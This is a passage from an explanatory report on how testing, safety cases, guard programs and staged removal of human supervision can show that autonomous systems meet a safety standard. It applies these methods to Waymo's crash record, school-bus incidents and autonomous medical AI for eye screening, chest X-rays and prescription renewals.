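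The refund shop can save its agent's proposals before the clerk changes them, so it doesn't need a simulator to find out what the agent would have done. It still needs a second, more careful check of some of the requests the clerk approved, to find the errors she missed.

### Counting smaller events

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so a company can measure the crash rate with far less driving. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), an email replying to the RAND study, suggested counting crashes instead. Bishop reckoned that about a million miles without a crash would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. He argued that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that stop many crashes from becoming fatal.

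Using crashes as a proxy for deaths works if a driverless car's crashes are about as likely to kill as a human driver's. In the American figures, there was roughly one death for every 174 reported crashes. A car that crashed half as often, but whose crashes were three times as likely to kill, would kill 50% more people and still look safer in a count of crashes. Bishop's point about seat belts also doesn't apply to pedestrians. A company that uses this proxy therefore needs to record how severe the crashes were and whom they hurt.

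The human crash rate is uncertain too, because people don't report every crash. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but 382 after correcting for unreported ones. If a company logged every crash its cars had and compared the total with the reported figure, cars that crashed as often as people would appear to crash about twice as often.

### Simulated driving

A company can also simulate whole journeys, which is cheaper than driving them and doesn't endanger anyone. Waymo uses what it calls simulated deployments to estimate how often its cars would have collided, then compares the result with human benchmarks. Engineers can also test each new version in the same simulated situations before it reaches the road.

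Waymo says that neither simulation nor real driving is enough by itself to decide confidently that its cars are ready. Littlewood and Strigini explain part of the reason. When fast computers make long tests practical, the main doubt is whether the simulator and the program that marks the results are right, rather than whether the test is long enough. Uber's designers made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. If the people who built a simulator made the same omission, a billion simulated miles would not reveal the problem.

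### Starting with prior evidence

The zero-failure rule assumes no prior knowledge of the system, but engineers usually know something about what they have built. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with test results. Littlewood and Strigini's formula is itself Bayesian, but it assumes an observer with no prior knowledge.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how much prior confidence can matter. Suppose engineers have examined a system's design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect it to run for about another 10n hours. Someone who knew only about those n hours would give it a one in 11 chance of running that much longer.

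Most of the improvement comes from the prior belief, though. A system without faults never fails, so if the engineers are right that there is a 95% chance the system has no faults, it has at least a 95% chance of running for 10n hours without failing, even before any test. A successful test of n hours raises that minimum only to about 96%. If the engineers were overconfident, the test will do little to correct their estimate.

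A developer's past record is not enough to justify such confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a company's first eight systems all met their target and nothing else is known, the ninth has a 90% chance of meeting its own. Bloomfield and Rushby would base the confidence on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, but they consider this infeasible at present for machine learning, the part of a driverless car where such understanding is most needed.

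Bayesian methods don't always shorten the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considered a fleet with 43 fatal failures in testing, about the number expected over the five billion miles in one of RAND's examples. Under the prior beliefs the paper assumed, a deliberately cautious Bayesian method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods.

### Safety cases

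A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that wrong refunds will cost no more than they did before. The smaller claims might be that the agent gets fewer than 1% of requests wrong and that no mistake can cost more than £100. Test results would support the first, and a limit on payments would support the second. A sceptic can then question a particular step, for instance by asking whether the test included requests about gifts.

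The author can also keep testing the claims once the system is in use. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the safety case may be wrong. If the argument that a car won't hit pedestrians depends partly on its keeping a metre away from them, the company can count how often its cars get closer. If one car does so too often, it may have a dirty sensor, while too many incidents across the fleet suggest a mistake in the design or in the safety case.

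Experts disagree about how much such arguments can establish. Before regulators decide that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems is sufficiently unlikely, they examine how engineers designed and built the systems as well as how they performed in tests. Bloomfield and Rushby think that the safety record of commercial aircraft justifies this approach. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that following good practice provides far less assurance than is needed, and in 2011 they complained that there was still little hard evidence of how well the practices work. The aircraft record supports the method for aircraft, whose designs have usually changed only a little from one generation to the next, but it is weaker support for a safety case about a driving program that nobody fully understands.

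### Simple programs that check complicated ones

Bloomfield and Rushby's main proposal is to rely less on the AI. A simpler program, which they call a guard, checks the AI's actions while it works and overrides any that are unsafe. In the refund shop, a guard could block any refund larger than the price of the order. Engineers can read this guard and test it thoroughly, so they don't have to show that the agent would never try to refund too much. Similarly, a conventional navigation system can keep a drone inside a permitted area, whatever the AI flying it does.

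However, a guard needs reliable information. The shop's guard can look up the price in a database, but it needs AI to judge from the photograph whether the lamp is really cracked. A guard in a car can use ordinary physics to calculate whether the car will stop in time, but only if it has the pedestrians' positions. In Tempe, Uber's system kept switching between classifying Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path, so a guard that relied on the same information would have done no better.

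Automatic emergency braking can work with simpler sensing, but it brakes abruptly and may give false alarms. It also covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions.

Another option is to have a second AI check the first. If each fails once in 10,000 cases, and they fail independently, both will fail on the same case only once in 100 million. But the same cases may be difficult for both. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Engineers could measure how often both AIs in a particular pair fail, but proving that this is rare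 enough would take as long as testing any other system with the same target failure rate.

### Removing the supervisor in stages

Since none of these methods removes all doubt beforehand, an organisation can remove supervision gradually and learn from the results. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in.

The shop can use the zero-failure rule to decide how large each stage should be. After n cases without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The system should therefore fail no more than 3m/n times on average over the next m cases. If the agent has decided 3,000 requests correctly under supervision, the shop could let it handle the next 300 alone and expect at most 0.3 mistakes. If it makes none, the next stage can be slightly larger. The shop could also start with cheap orders, though success with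 those is weak evidence that the agent will handle expensive ones correctly.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar approach, in which each year of operation provides the evidence to justify the next. A new system might need to run for only 100,000 hours in its first year, because few copies exist. If there is already strong confidence in the system, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin. They report that the engineer Philip Koopman criticises this approach when it relies only on tests and accumulating experience, but accepts it when confidence is justified beforehand. They agree with him that early users face a greater risk, but argue that the risk is tolerable from the start. That argument is weaker for a driverless car, because prior confidence in its software is hard to justify and pedestrians share the risk without having agreed to it.

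Early failures can also make a system safer later. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* starts from the problem that testing before use can't show a low enough failure rate for software such as an aircraft's. In Bloomfield and Rushby's summary of his model, keeping a fleet in service while engineers find and repair its faults makes it much safer in the long run under plausible assumptions, even if some repairs are imperfect. This depends on operators reporting failures and investigating them honestly, as airlines have to.

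The shop also relied on the clerk's checks to measure the agent's errors, so it gathers evidence more slowly as she checks fewer decisions. If she checks one in 20 at random, the shop has to process 6,000 requests before she has checked the 300 it needs to claim an error rate below 1%. A taxi firm, by contrast, would hear about a serious crash even without a supervisor in the car.

Small stages can also miss problems that occur only in a large fleet, such as the flood of requests for remote confirmation during the San Francisco power cut.

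## Do driverless cars meet the standard?

Kalra and Paddock showed in 2016 that a small test fleet couldn't drive far enough to show that its cars were safe. Waymo now has a large fleet, and it reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Other companies have published much less about their driving, so most of the evidence concerns Waymo.

The most detailed independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compares the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers in the same cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, released the preprint in July 2026.

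### How the Institute counted crashes

Until 2025, American rules required companies to report almost any contact an automated car had with anything else. The federal database includes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to report a crash only if it injures somebody or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of all human crashes go unreported. Comparing the number of reported crashes would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

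Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They dropped 241 of these, mostly because the car was off the public road, a person was driving it, or the incident wasn't really a crash.

They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or well-known company name. If an airbag went off, the answer was yes. If somebody complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers thought a police report unlikely. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and all three discussed the cases still in dispute. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577, and to be cautious they counted every "maybe" as a "yes".

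Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. For human drivers, the researchers used police records from the same urban areas and years, which cover about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles. They left out motorways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

| | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
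|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Crashes with a non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Driving into the car in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Crashes with pedestrians | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Crashes with cyclists | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

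Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers and had 81% fewer injury crashes. Seven of the 64 crash reports did not give the severity of any injury. If all seven of those crashes injured someone, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 72%.

The cyclist figure is based on three crashes. The true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than for human drivers to nearly four times as high, so the study doesn't rule out that the cars are safer overall but more dangerous for cyclists. Waymo's later data are more reassuring. By June 2026, its cars had been in nine crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with the 65 it estimated for human drivers over the same distance. They had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers.

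The results also differ by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only two reportable crashes there, in about half a million miles. One fewer would have put its rate 48% below the human one.

The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, with 25 crashes in 16 million miles. One possible reason for it is that the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. In Waymo's own benchmark, which gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, compared with 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues' study. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's estimate of unreported injuries, but without it the figure would still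 be about 4.6. Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is either modest or very large, depending on which streets one thinks are comparable.

### Could the comparison be misleading?

Coding the crashes involved a lot of judgement. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the cleaned-up database, and the researchers excluded 308 of them as too minor to report. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's crash rate would have been over 80% higher than the human rate.

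But for Waymo only to match human drivers, it would need to have had 203 reportable crashes, which would mean they had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308, or 45%. They also checked how often the federal reports mentioned the police. Across all companies, the police were involved in 16% of the crashes they had coded as unreportable. If the same share applied to Waymo's driverless cars, and all of those crashes should have been counted, Waymo's rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

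The mileage figures come from Waymo, and companies don't have to publish them. But if Waymo's cars crashed as often per mile as human drivers do, the company would have to be reporting more than three times the distance they drove.

A more serious problem is that Waymo's cars drove on different roads from human drivers. Nearly half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes (the limit was unknown for another 24% of human crashes). Nobody has broken down the mileage by speed limit, so the researchers couldn't adjust for it. Slow streets have many junctions, parked cars and pedestrians, so they may not have fewer crashes per mile, but those crashes are probably less serious. This makes the injury result less certain than the overall result. The study also provides no evidence about motorways, where 22% of the human crashes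 in those areas happened.

Robotaxis also drive part of the day with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to hurt in a crash. The car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Six of those 31 crashes caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes involving occupied cars. If the empty cars had had such crashes at the same rate as the occupied ones, the total would have risen from 21 to about 29. Waymo's rate would still have been about 66% below the human rate, counting the unknown cases on both sides.

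The human average also includes impaired and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues write that beating it doesn't make a driverless fleet "safe". If careful drivers crash 40% less often than average, their rate would be 2.4 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would be 47% lower than that. To match Waymo, they would have to crash 68% less often than average. Nobody knows whether they do, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and alert. Waymo gives this lack of data as its reason for not publishing a comparison with careful drivers.

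There is some evidence on how driverless cars compare with newer human-driven cars, which typically have better safety features. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars led to 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's safety page describes the study as still under peer review.

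None of these problems looks big enough to explain a 68% difference. Waymo's cars very probably crash less often than the average human driver on the city streets they serve, and perhaps less often than a careful driver.

### Waymo's newer figures

The Institute's data stop at the end of 2024, and Waymo has driven more than four-fifths of its driverless miles since then. Waymo estimates that by June 2026 its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or roughly 180 instead of 1,020. The reduction was also 82% for crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off.

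A company that measures its own safety can choose a flattering comparison. Waymo publishes its mileage and crash lists for others to check, and its methods come from peer-reviewed papers written by its own researchers. Its estimate of human injury crashes assumes that 32% are never reported to the police. Without that assumption, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Comparing Waymo's latest injury rate, 0.67 per million miles, with the Institute's lower human rate of 1.49 gives a reduction of 55%. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts the company's injuries more broadly than those of human drivers.

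Waymo also has a good answer to the objection about empty cars. Its airbags go off whether or not anybody is inside, and crashes severe enough to set one off were 95% less common than with human drivers.

Extra traffic is also unlikely to cancel out a benefit this large. If driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive more than five times as far as the cars they replaced before injury crashes increased.

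### Has Waymo shown that its cars kill fewer people?

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars up to the end of 2024. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The human drivers in the study had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 0.022 per million miles. Over Waymo's 50 million miles, one would expect

0.022 × 50 ≈ 1.1

If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−1.1), or about one in three. By the zero-failure rule, Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to claim a lower rate with 95% confidence. (RAND's figure was twice as long, partly because it counted deaths, whereas this study counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.)

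Waymo has now driven about twice that distance. At the human rate in the study, its cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. The actual number is important for judging whether they meet the standard.

| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

Waymo's safety page doesn't give a separate figure for deaths. The company says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them, so it combines them with serious injuries. On that combined measure it reports 95% fewer crashes, or 55 fewer, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 58. This is strong evidence that the cars are in fewer serious crashes, even though Waymo leaves out cases where it couldn't get a police report. But if all three crashes were fatal, the table shows that luck could still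 explain the low death rate. If at most one was, Waymo would have fairly good evidence that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. These calculations are approximate because they apply an older human rate from four cities to a service that has since spread to a fifth.

Waymo has had so few serious crashes that one or two more can noticeably change its figures. In July 2026 a driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to the company's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). In November a speeding car hit a Waymo that had stopped at a junction in Phoenix. One person had life-threatening injuries, according to *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, an entry in The Machine Record's incident register.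 A careful driver could hardly have avoided either crash, but Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so both may appear in its next figures. Five serious crashes instead of three would still be about 91% fewer than expected.

### School buses

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped until the lights go off. Waymo admitted in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars sometimes stopped for a bus, or began to, and then set off again too early. One car in Austin stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

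Waymo said it had updated the software in all the affected cars by mid-November 2025, but the violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026 the Austin school district had recorded 23 violations and Atlanta's schools nine. Both districts asked Waymo to stop offering rides while children were travelling to and from school. Austin's district said Waymo refused.

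Waymo replied that none of the Austin incidents had led to a collision, and that its cars performed better around school buses than human drivers. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, it said that human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 such violations a year.

A rough calculation gives little support to the claim that Waymo was better. People drove about 9.4 billion miles a year on the Austin area's ordinary roads, so 10,000 violations a year is about 1.1 per million miles. Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, and 23 violations over that distance is about the same rate. Waymo's true rate at the time was higher, because it had driven fewer miles by January. But the human rate is probably also too low, because the mileage covers a larger area than the school district. Without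 counts of how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus, one can't say which did better. Still, 10,000 violations a year reflects bad driving, since a careful and competent driver would have almost none.

One of the incidents was partly a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on a January morning in Austin, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The supervision arithmetic used f for this kind of error, where a person changes a correct decision into a wrong one. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped, so the car had at first performed better than the drivers around it.

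On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had worked. According to Claims Journal, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. If so, a later fix may have worked where the first one failed, although schools were closed for part of that time. The NTSB's separate investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months from January.

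Another recall concerned flooded roads. According to NHTSA, the cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. By 20 April 2026 Waymo had restricted where its cars could operate in bad weather and updated their maps, while it worked on a permanent fix. The restrictions are a sensible precaution, but they mean the cars do less of the work a human taxi driver would do.

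### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. She had got out of a car in a queue and run between it and the car in front, according to the NTSB findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

The Waymo was travelling at about 17 miles an hour. The company says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, braked hard and hit her at less than 6 miles an hour. It also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14.

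If the model is right, the car reacted much better than a person would have. But the comparison starts with both already going 17 miles an hour. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a line of stopped cars outside a school might have been going more slowly. Braking to a stop from 10 miles an hour takes only about a third of the distance it takes from 17, so a driver going 10 might not have hit the child.

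NHTSA is asking about this earlier stage. Its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), says it will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time, the place and the children nearby, and whether it kept to the speed limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reports that the collision happened about 40 feet past where the limit rises from 15 to 25 miles an hour. So the car was probably within the limit when it hit the child, though it may have been slightly over it moments before.

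A court that held machines to the human duty of care would have to decide the same question as NHTSA, and it would have to consider more than how quickly the car braked. Neither NHTSA nor NTSB has announced a conclusion, and NTSB still lists every aspect of the crash as under investigation.

### Cruise, Tesla and the missing miles

Waymo's record doesn't show that other driverless cars meet the standard. Cruise, which General Motors owned, was running a driverless service in San Francisco in 2023 when another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her. Cruise stopped driverless operations that October, and NHTSA later reached a settlement with the company over its failure to report the crash fully.

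The collision was bad luck, but dragging the woman afterwards was a different kind of failure, because a human driver would normally have stopped and found out where she was before moving the car. In a table of crash rates, this would be one crash with a serious injury, yet it helped end the whole service. The company's incomplete report also mattered, because regulators who can't watch the cars depend on what the operator tells them.

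The published data don't show whether Cruise's cars were otherwise safer than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars, 32 of them in San Francisco, but Cruise didn't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Its cars would have needed to drive about 12 million miles in San Francisco to match the human crash rate there. Waymo's driverless cars drove about 2.5 million miles in the city over 2022 and 2023. That gives some reason to suspect that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers, but Cruise may have driven much further than Waymo in those years.

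Tesla's robotaxis pose the same problem today. Tesla began its service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor the driving, and has since removed the monitors from some cars. Measuring how the cars perform alone would require separate crash and mileage figures for the unmonitored trips. The Institute's study ended before the service started, and IIHS says that companies other than Waymo don't release their driverless mileage. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* likewise describes Waymo as the only major robotaxi operator that releases this data.

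A count of crashes is almost meaningless without the mileage. A company whose unmonitored cars had ten reportable crashes would be doing worse than the average human driver in the Institute's study if they had driven two million miles, but better than Waymo if they had driven ten million. Teoh and colleagues want the federal government to require every company to report its miles by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. They also warn that reading every crash description by hand will soon be impractical as the fleets grow.

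## Does medical AI meet it when no clinician checks the result?

Much medical AI only advises a clinician. A few systems give patients results that nobody checks, or are meant to do so eventually. They have an easier job than a driverless car, because they answer one narrow question and can pass difficult cases to a clinician. The systems below act alone only when the answer is reassuring, for example that an X-ray is normal or that a patient can keep taking the same pills. A false reassurance is usually more dangerous than a false alarm, because a false alarm sends the patient to a clinician, who can correct the mistake.

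### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness, and treatment works best when doctors find it early. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could diagnose a disease without a clinician also interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and within seconds the system reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and so needs to see a specialist.

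*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. The clinic staff had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote without knowing the system's results. IDx, which makes the system, funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end.

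For 819 people, the trial had both a grade from the centre and an answer from the system.

| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease |
|---|---|---|
| System referred the patient | 173 | 65 |
| System cleared the patient | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags. Here it was 87% (173 of 198). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, which was 90% (556 of 621). Of the 581 people the system cleared, 25 (4.3%) had the disease. That share would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic, because the trial deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients.

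The missed cases were mostly the less urgent ones. The system flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed a threat to their sight. American guidelines recommend a yearly check for people with mild or no retinopathy, so a patient the system misses should be checked again a year later, though this won't help if the system consistently misses the same kind of eye.

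Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system against thresholds set in advance with input from the FDA, not against doctors examining the same patients. Their statistical test ruled out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. They also report that the system exceeded its targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. For sensitivity, only the best estimate exceeds the target, since the 95% confidence interval starts at 81.8%.

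The thresholds don't show whether the system does as well as a person. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists using an ophthalmoscope found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as defined by the same grading scale. Those studies had different patients, but they suggest that the system is at least as good as a specialist's ordinary examination at this one task. A trained person grading good photographs might do better than either. (The section "Which human must the machine match?" covers the choice of human comparison.)

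Researchers have since tested other systems. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites an evaluation of EyeArt on 30,405 consecutive screenings in the English national programme, where it found 95.7% of the cases that needed referral. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) compares a third system with a reading centre's experts in over 1,200 patients, much as the 2018 trial did. Studies like these measure whether a system reads eyes correctly. To find out how many people keep their sight, researchers would also have to follow the patients the system clears and check whether those it refers get treatment.

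### Signing off only the clearly normal X-rays

A system can decline to answer some cases, which is called abstention. The eye system abstains when photographs aren't good enough. In the trial this happened to 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease. A clinic that treated "no result" as a negative result would miss all 10. If it instead referred everyone without a result, 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88%) would get a referral.

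Abstention matters more for chest X-rays, because a hospital can use it to decide how much work to give the AI. The AI signs off the films it rates as clearly normal, and radiologists read the rest. Two measures of how well this works are coverage, the share of all films that the AI signs off, and the miss rate, the share of signed-off films that are actually abnormal.

Making the AI stricter about what it calls normal lowers both. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies have achieved sensitivities above 99% at thresholds set for autonomous use, but with specificities of only 28% to 67%. The table shows what this could mean for 10,000 films, 1,200 of them abnormal. That is close to the mix in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024),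 an evaluation at an English hospital trust in which 458 of 522 films were normal. The specificities in the last two rows are the ends of Nash and colleagues' range, and the other settings are invented.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Films signed off (coverage) | Abnormal films among them | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 85% | 7,540 (75%) | 60 | 0.8% |
| Strict | 99% | 67% | 5,908 (59%) | 12 | 0.2% |
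| Very strict | 99.9% | 28% | 2,465 (25%) | 1 | 0.05% |

Going from the loose setting to the very strict one prevents 59 misses but gives radiologists about 5,000 more films to read. The time saved is probably smaller than the coverage suggests, since clearly normal films are presumably quick to read. Nash and colleagues also warn that radiologists who see only the difficult films may tire sooner and become less sure of what normal looks like.

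The miss rate depends on the patients as well as the software. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20% for the share of chest films that show disease. At the strict setting, the miss rate would be about 0.015% where 1% of films are abnormal and about 0.37%, or 25 times as high, where 20% are. A hospital therefore can't rely on a miss rate measured at another hospital.

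Whether 0.2% is good enough depends on how often radiologists miss something on the same films, not on their overall error rate. Nash and colleagues propose that an autonomous tool should at least meet the standards Britain's Royal College of Radiologists sets for people who report chest X-rays.

Showing this takes many films. Even if a tool had signed off all 458 normal films in Kumar and colleagues' sample and none of the abnormal ones, the zero-failure rule would only let us claim that its miss rate is below about 0.65%.

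Hospitals normally find reporting errors by comparing one reader's work with another's, which they can't do if nobody reads the film. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists could re-read a random sample. But if they re-read 5% of the 5,908 films signed off at the strict setting, they would have a 54% chance of finding none of the 12 misses. A sample that size would reveal only a serious deterioration in the system's performance.

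The Lithuanian company Oxipit has European approval for a tool that reports normal chest X-rays autonomously. British hospitals can't use such a tool autonomously, because the rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign each report, according to Nash and colleagues.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. State law doesn't allow this, so Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

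The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a treatment, change a dose or prescribe controlled drugs. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The patient proves who she is and photographs the pill bottle. The AI checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

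Utah plans to remove human review in stages, a method covered in "How can anyone show that the standard is met?". The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the review comes afterwards. Physicians then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

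The condition for moving past the first phase is vague. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that "consistent safety must be demonstrated." The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for passing. The eye trial set its thresholds before it began, so nobody could adjust them to fit the results.

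TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results Utah published for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They considered the AI overcautious in 31% of the cases where it did not recommend renewal.

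Coverage, in the sense used for X-rays, was 72%. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed 720, and a physician would have held up about 65 of those. The physician may have been wrong about some of those 65. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second physician reviewed the cases the first had questioned, and that at least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of all the cases the AI would have renewed. Neither accepted the remaining 3%, which is about 22 of every 1,000 requests.

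The 97% is generous, because the second physician apparently looked only at cases where the first had disagreed with the AI. Reviewing the approved renewals again would probably have raised some objections too. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. They judged each renewal by the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about.

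The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the state had heard of no serious safety incidents after about three months of the pilot. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. But a physician was approving every renewal, so these results don't show how the AI would perform alone. In October 2026 a physician still had to approve each one, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

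The first two phases are also too small to detect rare harm reliably. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, and each patient made one request, there would be a 29% chance of seeing no serious harm among 1,250 patients.

In April, the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, asked for the pilot to be suspended. The Department of Commerce refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every decision. That is a good reason for continuing the first phase, but not for starting the next one. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe.

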